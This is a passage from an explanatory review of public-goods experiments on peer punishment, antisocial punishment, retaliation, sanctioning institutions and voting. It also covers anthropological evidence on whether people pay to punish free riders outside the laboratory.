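Nikiforakis and Normann found that the ratio could determine whether punishment left the group better off at all, yet it was the least useful feature for predicting efficiency in the larger experiment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than how punishment works, or that the model may have learned accidental patterns from the first wave that did not hold in the second.

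The two findings are also compatible, because the ratio could matter a great deal in some games and still be a poor predictor across all of them. Nikiforakis and Normann changed only the ratio, in groups of four that could not talk. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether knowing the ratio improves predictions across games that differ in many other ways. If players have agreed to contribute and rarely punish anyone, the ratio hardly affects their earnings. When they do punish, a higher ratio means that each token spent deters free riding more strongly but also destroys more of the group's money.

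The analysis of which features matter was exploratory and based on only 20 test games, so it is better evidence that communication matters a great deal than that the ratio doesn't matter.

### Do longer games always help?

In Alsobay and colleagues' model, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The benefit was smaller when players could see one another's earnings, perhaps because contributors who saw free riders earning more lost the motivation to punish them.

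This finding seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round experiment, in which players gained from punishment although they could not talk. But Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted at most 30 rounds, so they could not show whether silent groups need longer to benefit. Their finding is also a pattern across many kinds of game, while the 50-round experiment used one favourable to punishment, with groups of only three in which each member could see what the other two had contributed.

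The groups also differed in how much their contributions could rise. Punishment added 9.6 tokens to contributions in the 50-round game, so groups without it cannot have averaged more than 10.4 of their 20 tokens. Alsobay and colleagues' groups already contributed 73 percent of their endowment without punishment, which left much less room for an increase.

Their participants also differed in that nearly all came from an online panel in the United States, Britain and Canada and played for small sums with strangers. Using similar participants makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the design of the game, but the study doesn't show how punishment works in populations with other habits and expectations. Almaatouq, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that there is a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers to run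 a similar experiment in the setting they care about.

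## What happens when cooperators are punished or the punished strike back?

Punishment deters free riding only if free riders are the ones punished. In some places, however, players often punish people who gave at least as much as they did (antisocial punishment). Players may also punish whoever punished them (counter-punishment), but many of the experiments described so far made that difficult by hiding who had punished whom.

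### How each can undo deterrence

In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. To deter this, the others must take at least 12 more tokens from a free rider than from a contributor. If they take 18 from a free rider and none from contributors, free riding doesn't pay. If they also take 9 from each contributor, the difference is only 9, so a selfish player keeps the tokens.

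Counter-punishment makes punishing more expensive. At a punishment ratio of 3, a player who spends 2 tokens takes 6 from a free rider. If the free rider retaliates by taking 6 back, the punisher loses 8 tokens in total to take away 6. Even if free riders retaliate only a quarter of the time, the expected cost of punishing rises from 2 tokens to 3.5, and the effective ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7. Nikiforakis and Normann found that contributions rose over time at a ratio of 3 but not at a ratio of 2.

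### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each, a return of 0.4 and a punishment ratio of 3. They saw what each other member had contributed, but not who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues chose students of similar age and social background so that differences between cities would be less likely to reflect different kinds of participants.

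The table's first two columns of figures give average contributions out of 20 tokens. The last column gives the share of students who punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, calculated from a reanalysis by Suleiman and Samid (2021), *Punishment Strategies across Societies*.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Students who punished a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
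| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 21% |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 36% |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 34% |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 27% |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 30% |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 32% |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 49% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 57% |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 79% |
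| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 50% |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 60% |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 66% |

Students' contributions without punishment poorly predicted their contributions with it. Without punishment, contributions were similar in Nottingham and Athens, at 6.9 and 6.4 tokens. Once students could punish, contributions rose to 15.0 in Nottingham and fell to 5.7 in Athens. In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

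Students punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in every city, but their punishment of cooperators varied much more. In some cities, they punished cooperators as harshly as free riders. The more a city's students spent on this antisocial punishment, the less they contributed (rank correlation −0.90). In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors also responded less to each point of punishment they received (−0.87).

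These correlations don't prove that antisocial punishment kept contributions low. In cities where students later punished cooperators heavily, contributions were already lower in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. Perhaps those students expected cooperators to be punished, or perhaps less cooperative people give less and punish cooperators more. But the pattern also holds between groups in the same city. For each extra point of antisocial punishment in a group's average, contributions in rounds two to ten were about 1.3 tokens lower, after allowing for the group's initial contributions and how much its members punished free riders.

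The effect on earnings varied even more between cities. Suleiman and Samid's figures imply that in the top nine cities in the table, students earned within about 2.5 tokens a round of what they had earned without punishment. In the other seven, they earned at least 6 tokens a round less. In Muscat, earnings fell from about 26 tokens a round to 11, although contributions hardly changed. Students there would have earned 20 tokens a round each if nobody had contributed or punished.

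Suleiman and Samid also question whether punishment works mainly by reforming free riders. Across the 16 cities, the option to punish raised contributions most among students who punished only free riders and those who never punished. Much of that increase came in the first round, before anyone could have been punished. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment matters, but weaker evidence about whom it affects, because a free rider who responds to the threat by contributing everything will rarely meet anyone who gave more, and so is likely to be counted in one of these two groups.

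### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in two characteristics of each country. One was the strength of its civic norms, measured by how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other was an index of the rule of law, which covers things such as the quality of the courts and police. Students punished free riders more and cooperators less in countries with stronger civic norms. Where the rule of law was stronger, they punished cooperators less but did not punish free riders significantly more.

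Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment complements the law, because peer punishment seemed to work best in countries that already had effective courts and police. Some scholars have argued instead that informal punishment substitutes for the law where it is weak.

The evidence for this is weaker than the sample of 1,120 participants might suggest. The 16 cities are in 15 countries, so there are at most 15 different values for each national characteristic, but the statistical tests treated every group of four as an independent observation. Antisocial punishment was also related to other features of a country, such as how individualistic its culture is, and these are hard to separate with so few countries. Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, since six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also scored well on political rights and press freedom.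 National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit, because it scores poorly on democracy but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

### Why would anyone punish a cooperator?

Herrmann and colleagues thought that in most cities, revenge was the most likely reason players punished cooperators. Players could not see who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect contributors. In the pooled data from all the cities, students who had been punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next.

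Suleiman and Samid dispute this. When each city is analyzed separately, the relationship is statistically significant in only seven, and two of those, Samara and Seoul, are among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment. Some of the other six high-antisocial-punishment cities may have had too few participants to show a significant relationship. Athens and Dnipropetrovsk had 11 groups each, while Samara had 38.

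Their own experiment tests the idea more directly. In Haifa, 192 students played six rounds with punishment, either in fixed groups or in groups where no two players met twice. If revenge drives antisocial punishment, there should be less of it among strangers, who can't retaliate against someone they never meet again. The students spent about the same on it in both versions. They also did not punish cooperators significantly more after being punished in either version, so there is no clear evidence that they took their anger out on strangers instead. With only 18 fixed groups and five sessions of strangers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

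One-off games rule out revenge, and their results are mixed. Gächter and Herrmann found antisocial punishment in such games in Russia but almost none in Switzerland, so revenge cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (2021), Weber, Beranek and colleagues compared students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey and found only small differences in antisocial punishment. The American and British students contributed more, mostly because they expected others to do so, and were more likely to expect punishment for free riding. These results suggest that part of the gap between cities in the 2008 study developed over repeated rounds, although that study did not include Morocco.

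Another possible motive is dislike of people who give more. Low contributors may feel that generous players make them look bad, or may be suspicious of generosity. But in Suleiman and Samid's reanalysis, just 7 percent of students punished only cooperators, while 35 percent punished both cooperators and free riders. Suleiman and Samid call the second group "norm-keepers", who may be punishing any departure from a middling standard. The label may not fit everyone in the group, because the scheme puts every student into one of four categories. Someone who punished many free riders and a single equal contributor presumably counts as a norm-keeper.

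In *Who punishes*, Andrews (2025) reanalysed the same data by how much the punished players had contributed, regardless of what the punisher had given. For each extra token a player contributed, others generally spent 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less on punishing that player. Contributing more did not increase punishment in any city, though it did not significantly reduce punishment in Riyadh and Muscat. Players who contributed nothing sometimes punished cooperators, but they punished other free riders more often.

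Andrews's findings are compatible with those of Herrmann and colleagues because antisocial punishment is defined relative to what the punisher gave. If two players contribute nothing and one punishes the other, that counts as antisocial punishment even though the target is a free rider. The punisher may want the other player to start contributing, as hypocritical free riders do in Heckathorn's theory. But Andrews also cites a 2018 reanalysis by Fu and Putterman, who counted punishment of people who had given more than their group's average and reached similar results, so the definition does not explain the whole problem.

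Rivalry could also be a motive. At a ratio of 3, each token spent on punishment raises the punisher's earnings by 2 tokens relative to the target's, so someone who wants to earn more than others has a reason to punish anyone. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used six games to separate this motive from others. They gave 2,010 people, in representative samples from Britain and the United States, the chance to punish players who had stolen money and players who had not. In one game the ratio was 1, so punishing could not improve the punisher's relative position. The most common strategy was never to punish. Those who did punish seemed to want to equalise earnings more than to change anyone's behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because the games involved theft instead of contributions and neither country had much antisocial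 punishment in the 2008 study.

Some players may also punish cooperators by mistake. In Riyadh and Muscat, punishment depended so little on contributions that random choices could have produced a similar pattern. But random mistakes would not explain why students in seven other cities punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. The mix of motives probably differs from place to place.

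### Letting the punished strike back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a third stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

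An early draft, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gives more detail, but its main sessions had only 60 students. The rules otherwise followed Fehr and Gächter's. In six fixed groups, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 when players could punish and retaliate. With retaliation allowed, contributions had fallen to 2.7 by the final round. In three further groups, where players could punish but not retaliate, contributions averaged 14.8.

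Only 30 percent of punished players in the fixed groups gave more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The average punishment in these groups was also heavier than in theirs, so lighter punishment cannot explain the difference. Nikiforakis suggests that punished players saw how reluctant the others were to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

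In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds, while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little, and from the seventh round they cut their contributions substantially. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points over ten rounds without getting the others to cooperate more.

### Do teams handle retaliation better?

In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) tested whether three people who have to agree on a decision are calmer than one person acting alone. They recruited 336 students at the University of York, who played either as individuals or in teams of three. Each game had four individuals or four teams and lasted 15 rounds, with a ratio of 3 for both punishment and retaliation. Before each decision, team members chatted for a minute and each submitted a number, and the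 middle number became the team's choice.

The option to punish and retaliate raised contributions only modestly, and the increase was not statistically significant for either individuals or teams. The average losses in the table, given in points worth 3 pence each, show why enforcing cooperation was unattractive.

| Who lost points | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average contributors, when punished | 2.44 | 1.51 |
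| Other contributors, when punished | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Punishers of below-average contributors, from retaliation | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| Punishers of other contributors, from retaliation | 2.93 | 1.33 |

Players mostly punished low contributors, but those who did so suffered about as much retaliation as those who punished anyone else. The differences in retaliation were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

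The teams' chat messages offer some evidence about motives. Two coders sorted the messages into categories, and Kamei and Tabero compared these with the teams' decisions. Teams punished more when their members complained about low contributions or expressed emotions such as anger. The only category that predicted retaliation was an emotional reaction to being punished. Nikiforakis had concluded that retaliation was partly strategic, which might also be true, since people do not always state their strategy in a one-minute chat.

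This experiment does not show how much of the weakness was due to retaliation, because every group that could punish also faced possible retaliation. With only 10 to 12 groups in each condition, it could also have missed a moderate increase in contributions.

### When groups avoid feuds

Long feuds are rare in the laboratory, often because players avoid punishing in the first place. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2011 experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann in which players decided how many stages of punishment each round would have. Few groups feuded. But when players kept the same identifying number across rounds, so that they could retaliate in later rounds, they became much less willing to punish free riders. Contributions then declined over time.

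In 2015, Engelmann and Nikiforakis let fixed groups play 30 rounds with few limits on who could punish whom, and found no evidence that punishment raised earnings even with that many rounds. This result is less encouraging than that of Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round experiment, although the number of rounds may explain some of the difference.

Retaliation can also be useful, depending on whom it targets. In a 2006 experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, a second punishment stage made players less likely to punish high contributors, presumably because they could now be punished for it. But players also punished those who had punished free riders, and groups were no better off overall. Denant-Boemont and colleagues reported in 2007 that some players used the extra stage to punish people who had failed to punish low contributors. Some evolutionary models rely on this behaviour, but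 players also often took revenge, and cooperation was lower than in games without the extra stage.

Punishment usually keeps some of its deterrent effect. Contributions in Nikiforakis's published experiment were still higher than in groups with no punishment, and in York the option to punish helped stop individuals' contributions from declining. Balafoutas and colleagues found in 2014 that deterrence may not weaken even when enforcement does. In their game, one player could take money from another, and a third could punish the taker. When the taker could retaliate, the third player was much less willing to punish, but takers behaved no more selfishly than before. The game was played only once, so takers had no chance to learn from earlier rounds that they were likely to go unpunished.

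Groups do better when their members can explain themselves. Andrighetto and colleagues had 192 students in Valencia play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with permanent ID numbers and the option to punish and retaliate. In some groups, players could send a message with a punishment saying how much people should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to send a message to the person they were punishing. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings compared with groups that had neither, and allowing both brought no further gain. Players who could send messages did not punish significantly less, so the messages probably helped mainly by clarifying what players expected of one another.

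## Do people choose to have sanctions, and who should impose them?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided whether players could punish one another. Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a group whose rules they dislike or vote to change them. They can also pay someone else to punish.

### Letting players choose their group

In 2006, the economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in which players chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Researchers have since tried this design on language models. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) describes the experiment in full, along with several follow-ups.

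The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player joined one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and played a public-goods game with its other members. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could use to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each token spent on reward added 1. After each round, players saw what everyone in both groups had contributed and earned. The list was anonymous and in a new order each time, which made feuds difficult.

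A player in this game earns 52 tokens a round if everyone in the group contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. Punishment is cheap for each player when many share the cost. If all 12 players are in the same group, a lone free rider gains 17.3 tokens by keeping everything, and the other 11 can cancel that gain by spending just over half a token each.

Only 37 percent of players chose sanctions in the first round. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the group without sanctions, but they punished so much that they earned less (38.1 tokens against 44.4). Free riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, and more players did the same in the second round. Earnings in that group then fell. From the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and players switched to sanctions.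 By the last round, 93 percent of all players had chosen sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 tokens on average.

The people who chose sanctions at the start were probably more cooperative than the rest, which could explain the gap in contributions in the first round. This difference cannot explain the final result, because by then nearly everyone had chosen sanctions. When players moved to the group with sanctions, 80 percent contributed more than they had the round before, and 27 percent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

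About 63 percent of newcomers punished somebody as soon as they arrived. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, because a selfish player would have contributed to avoid punishment but spent nothing on punishing others. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned only 1.3 percent less than those who did not.

In a follow-up, groups that could only punish did as well as groups that could both punish and reward. Groups that could only reward cooperated fairly well at first, but their contributions declined. Gürerk found a similar pattern when a team leader chose between rewarding and punishing the other members. Almost all leaders preferred rewards at first, but most later chose punishment. Cooperation eventually broke down in the teams whose leaders used rewards.

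The initial reluctance seems to have come partly from wrong expectations. Participants who had read about the results of an earlier session were more willing to join the group with punishment, reached full cooperation sooner and spent less on punishing.

### The same experiment in seven laboratories

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 participants, 144 in each of seven European laboratories. They set the criteria for a successful replication beforehand. In the last round, at least 75 percent of players had to choose sanctions, these players had to form a majority in significantly more than half of the sets of 12, and both contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without.

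Five laboratories met all of these criteria. The table gives their reported results for the last round, in tokens, ordered by how much more players earned with sanctions.

| Laboratory | Players choosing sanctions | Contributions with sanctions | Contributions without | Extra earnings with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
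| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The figures for groups without sanctions presumably include earlier rounds too. In Zurich, only five players were still in such groups at the end, too few for the comparison across 12 sets that Lo Iacono and colleagues report. Including earlier rounds may also explain why they give 3.2 tokens for the original experiment, while Gürerk gives 0 for the last round.

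Oxford fell short on earnings and on the share of players choosing sanctions, and Warsaw only on earnings. In both places, the problem was the cost of punishment rather than a lack of cooperation. With contributions of 18 tokens, players in Warsaw would have earned nearly 51 tokens each if nobody had punished, but they earned 45.8. In the last round, punishment destroyed about 5 tokens per player in Warsaw, about 6 in Oxford and less than 2 in Zurich.

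Between 53 and 69 percent of players chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance found in the original study did not replicate. But in every laboratory, the players who chose sanctions earned less at first. They earned significantly more after round five in every laboratory except Valencia, where it took until about round ten.

This supports the result for European students much more strongly than seven sets of players in one laboratory could. Lo Iacono and colleagues had also planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic prevented them. None of their seven cities is in a country where Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found punishment ineffective. The closest evidence comes from Turkey, where a 2021 experiment by Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi broadly confirmed the original findings with a somewhat different design. In Herrmann and colleagues' Istanbul sessions,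 where students could not choose their group, contributions stayed low even with punishment. Being able to leave may help, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### How a central sanction works

Players in these experiments still had to punish one another personally. Under a central sanction, they instead pay into an enforcement fund in advance. The fund can fine both free riders and members who contributed to the public good but not to the fund.

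In 2010, Sigmund and colleagues used an evolutionary model to compare peer punishment with a punishment fund supported by members. Zhang, Li and colleagues turned the model into an experiment in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2015). In the experiment, contributing cost 1 unit and produced 3, which the other members shared. A peer punisher paid 0.5 for each free rider, who then lost 1. A member who supported the fund paid 0.5 in advance, and everyone the fund punished lost 1 for each member who had paid.

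Suppose four members of a group of five contribute and are willing to enforce contributions. The fifth member's payoff is then:

| What the fifth member does | Peer punishment | Fund that fines only free riders | Fund that also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes and enforces | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contributes but does not enforce | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Does neither | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under peer punishment, someone who would never punish earns as much as a punisher and looks the same to the others, so non-punishers can again spread by chance until free riding becomes profitable. A fund that fines only free riders is even less stable, because every member gains 0.5 by not paying into it.

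If the fund also fines non-payers, a member who stops paying saves 0.5 but loses 4. Non-payers are easy to identify even when everyone contributes, so this arrangement is very stable. But each member earns only 1.5, compared with 2 under successful peer punishment, because members must pay the fee even when there is nobody to fine.

Sigmund and colleagues' model, like Hauert and colleagues', lets people stay out of the game for a safe income. In both models, free riders win if nobody can stay out. If the punishment fund doesn't fine people who fail to pay into it, peer punishment prevails most of the time, although it sometimes breaks down and has to re-establish itself. If the fund does fine them, central sanctions take over and last.

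### Testing peer punishment against a fund

Zhang and colleagues had 238 students in Vienna play 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In every round, players could stay out or join a game with no punishment, with peer punishment, or with a punishment fund. In half the groups, the fund was used to fine only free riders, and in the other half it was also used to fine players who had not paid into it.

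In the second version, where the fund fined players who did not pay into it, most players settled on the fund in six of the nine groups. This happened in none of the nine groups without that fine. Players who chose the game with a fund paid into it in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions when non-payers were fined, but in only 54 of 1,149 when they were not. Over the whole experiment, players contributed to the public good in 88 percent of decisions in the version with the fine and 49 percent in the version without it.

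The fund was almost as efficient as peer punishment. When the fund fined non-payers, players earned an average of 4.46 units a round with it, compared with 4.49 with peer punishment. Both figures include a starting sum of 3 units. Players would have earned 5 units with peer punishment if everyone had contributed, but free riding and fines used up nearly all of that advantage over the fund. The experiment left out the main weaknesses of both arrangements, since nobody could retaliate or punish a contributor, and the fund could not be corrupt.

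In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, the fund, or "police", was much less efficient. The groups played 25 rounds, and fines for people who contributed but did not enforce began after round ten. In groups that could use both the police and peer punishment, peer punishment almost disappeared once the new fines began, and a majority of players paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds. In groups that had only the police, the new fines increased cooperation but reduced earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round.

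The price of the police explains most of this. A player earned €1.05 a round if everyone contributed and nobody punished, but each supporter paid €0.50 for the police. Even perfect cooperation left only €0.55, not much more than the €0.40 a player could get by staying out. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately set a high price to test whether players would choose the stable arrangement over the more profitable one. But every group played without the extra fines before it played with them, so growing experience may account for part of the change.

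A cheaper authority can leave players better off. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar game, played by 125 students in Kiel in groups of five. A single taxpayer was enough to establish the authority, and taxpayers shared most of its cost. If all five paid, the tax was €0.15 each, so full cooperation left each player with €0.90. When the authority fined tax evaders as well as free riders, the share of players contributing rose from 61 to 97 percent, and average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

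Central fines can raise contributions when players don't have to pay to administer them. In *Asymmetric Roles of Different Punishments under Centralized Sanctions* (2024), a computer program fined anyone who contributed less than the average of their group of four. The lower fine was 1 token for each token below the average. For a player below the average, giving one token less saved 0.6 tokens but raised the fine by 0.75, so even a selfish player had reason to keep up with the average. Contributions rose from 8.5 to 16.1 tokens out of 20 with this fine, and to 18.2 with a fine three times as high. Yet participants earned slightly less on average with fines than without them, so the fines seem to have offset the gains from cooperation.

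### Moving or voting

Hilbe and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing an authority. After playing with both kinds of authority, each player in ten groups chose one anew every round for the last 15 rounds and played only with those who had made the same choice. The other 15 groups held a single majority vote, which bound everyone for all 15 rounds.

In ten groups, players could choose every round between an authority that fined tax evaders and one that did not. All ten groups had earned more when the authority fined evaders, but in eight of them most players began by choosing the authority that did not. Of the 15 groups that voted, 12 chose to fine evaders. Over the 15 rounds, players who had voted earned an average of €0.86 a round, compared with €0.64 for players who could choose an authority every round.

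Among players who could move, the share choosing the stricter authority rose from 20 percent in the first five rounds to 55 percent in the last five. Gürerk's players had 30 rounds to move, so a longer experiment in Kiel might have narrowed the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from voting itself. The vote committed players for 15 rounds, which may have made them think further ahead. It also bound the other group members, whereas a player who moved to the stricter authority could not make anyone else follow. Hilbe and colleagues mention both explanations, but the experiment cannot separate them. Having players vote every round would help to do so.

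Players who vote between peer punishment and a fund don't always choose the fund. Zhang and colleagues describe two such experiments, one by Kamei and colleagues and one by Markussen and colleagues, in which peer punishment did remarkably well and central sanctions did poorly. However, the central sanctions in these experiments did not include fines for non-payers.

### Does a chosen rule work better than an imposed one?

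In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's harvesting game, groups that voted for fines did better than groups that had fines imposed on them, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with. That difference could produce a gap even if voting had no effect. Suppose half of all players would vote for fines and contribute 16 tokens under them, while the other half would vote against and contribute 8. In a group that adopts fines by three votes to one, members contribute 14 tokens on average. Groups with imposed fines contain equal numbers of both types on average, so their members contribute an average of 12.

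In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) removed this problem by having participants vote on a policy to encourage cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, with a computer sometimes overriding the vote at random. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same policy, but differed in whether the players or the computer had chosen it. The policy increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it.

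*The Democracy Effect* reanalysed these data, weighting each type of voter by its share of all participants. In the example above, this would count both types equally and reduce the average from 14 to 12. The effect of choosing remained in the 2010 data. But there was no such effect under the same method in another experiment, in which people worked on a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

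Players may learn from a vote what to expect from one another, which would explain both results. If most of a group has just voted for a policy that encourages cooperation, a conditional cooperator has good reason to think the others will cooperate. Such expectations don't matter when people work only for themselves.

*Inherited Institutions* (2019) supports this explanation. Participants either voted on a sanction or had the outcome assigned to them, and a second set of participants then inherited the result. The first set cooperated more under a sanction they had voted for than under an assigned one. The second set cooperated no more under a sanction their predecessors had voted for than under one their predecessors had been assigned. If people cooperated simply because a rule had come from a fair vote, the second set should have cooperated more under the voted sanction too. However, they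 could learn nothing from their predecessors' vote about the people they were now playing with.

### Groups within groups

A vote or a fund can settle what members owe one group, but people often belong to a small group within a larger one. In *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2024) placed two local groups within a global group. Participants could keep their money, contribute to a good that benefited only their local group, or contribute to one that benefited everybody.

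Punishment was less effective in this game than in a game with a single group. It increased cooperation only among participants who had first played the single-group game with some success. Otten and colleagues conclude that it helps to start on a small scale.

Part of the difficulty is probably that players can disagree about who is free riding. Suppose each local group has four members, a token given locally earns each of them 0.4, and a token given globally earns each of all eight players 0.3. The global contribution is worth more in total (2.4 tokens against 1.6), but a player's local partners each get more from the local one. They may see someone who gives only locally as a good member, while the other four players get nothing from that person. If some players punish local contributors and others punish global ones, players get no clear signal about what to do. Participants who had already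 learned to cooperate in a single group may have found it easier to agree on whom to punish.

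## Do people pay to punish free riders outside the laboratory?

In the experiments described so far, an experimenter gave people a way to punish. In 2012, the philosopher Guala argued that there was no good evidence that real communities sustain cooperation by having individuals punish free riders at their own expense. The journal printed 32 commentaries with his article, some by researchers whose work he had criticised.

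### Two readings of the experiments

Guala accepts what he calls the narrow reading of punishment experiments, that they measure motives, and knows of nobody who rejects it. For example, a player who spends 2 tokens to take 6 from a stranger in the last round reveals a dislike of free riding that would be hard to observe elsewhere.

On the wide reading, the experiments also reproduce what keeps people cooperating in ordinary life. Fehr and Gächter took this view, writing that punishing free riders matters in real life too. Camerer and Fehr suggested in 2004 that small groups need no formal rules for sharing food if enough members are willing to punish those who refuse.

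Guala argues mainly that evidence for the narrow reading does not support the wide one. In most experiments, players can show disapproval only by paying to punish, and anonymity protects them from revenge. People who could also complain, gossip or walk away might never pay to punish anyone. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that link the option to punish with more cooperation prevent the targets from retaliating. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies, which found that punishment raised cooperation more where people were wealthier and trusted one another more. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias in favour of studies where punishment worked.

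Running the same game in a remote village does not show whether people pay to punish free riders in everyday life, because the villagers still have only the options the experimenter gives them. A natural field experiment changes one thing in people's ordinary surroundings, ideally without their knowing they are in a study. Guala knew of no such experiment on costly punishment, so he turned to anthropological evidence.

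### What counts as costly punishment

People punish one another in every society, so examples of punishment alone do not support the wide reading. The punisher must also give something up, and the punishment must help sustain cooperation.

Guala distinguishes two kinds of cost. Punishment has an absolute cost if the punisher loses more by punishing than they gain from the cooperation that follows. It has a relative cost if the punisher ends up worse off than members who left the punishing to others. Suppose one member of a band of five stops hunting, and punishment would bring that person back. Their return would be worth 3 units of food to each of the other four.

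| Who punishes | Net gain to each punisher | Net gain to each of the others | Absolute cost? | Relative cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who loses 2 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| One person, who loses 4 | −1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| All four, who lose 1 each | 2 | – | No | No |

Only the second case needs strong reciprocity to explain why anyone punishes. In the first, a selfish person would punish if nobody else was going to, but would still do worse than the others. In the third, everyone gains equally, but each member has to trust the rest to join in.

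An anthropologist who sees a fight can rarely tell whether punishing someone will leave the punisher worse off. The injuries are visible at once, but a reputation for fierceness may bring benefits only years later. Guala therefore claims only that nobody has measured the costs and benefits of punishment in small societies well enough to show that punishers end up worse off, not that punishment has no costs.

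### How small societies treat free riders

Guala's main source is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who ranked the sanctions in small societies from ridicule and gossip through ostracism to killing. Killing is the most dangerous for the punisher and is not especially rare. But most violence within these groups arises from sexual conflict rather than economic free riding, and threatens cooperation more than it protects it. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, for example, club fights between two men often escalate until the group splits.

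Boehm adds in a commentary that ethnographers had reported executions in 24 of 50 societies of mobile foragers. Eleven societies had executed people for malicious sorcery and five for repeated murder, but only one for cheating over shared meat and one for theft. Colonial governments treated executions as murder, so people may have hidden some of them. In a smaller sample of ten societies, six had assigned the killing to a close relative of the offender, which made revenge unlikely.

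The best quantitative evidence comes from Polly Wiessner's work among the Ju/'hoansi (!Kung) in Botswana. In a sample of 171 episodes of punishment, most of the sanctions were purely verbal. She estimated that 8 percent of episodes had bad consequences for the punishers, counting damaged friendships and the loss of a group member. Physical confrontations occurred in 2 percent of episodes and never caused serious injury. None of the episodes with bad consequences concerned sharing or economic free riding, and people mostly ignored those who shirked.

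In a commentary, Wiessner gave a slightly different count of six costly cases out of 124. Three were about land rights, two about sexual promiscuity and one about removing an ageing leader. The land disputes come closest to the problem of protecting a commons. In all six cases, more than five people shared the cost, so nobody had to punish alone.

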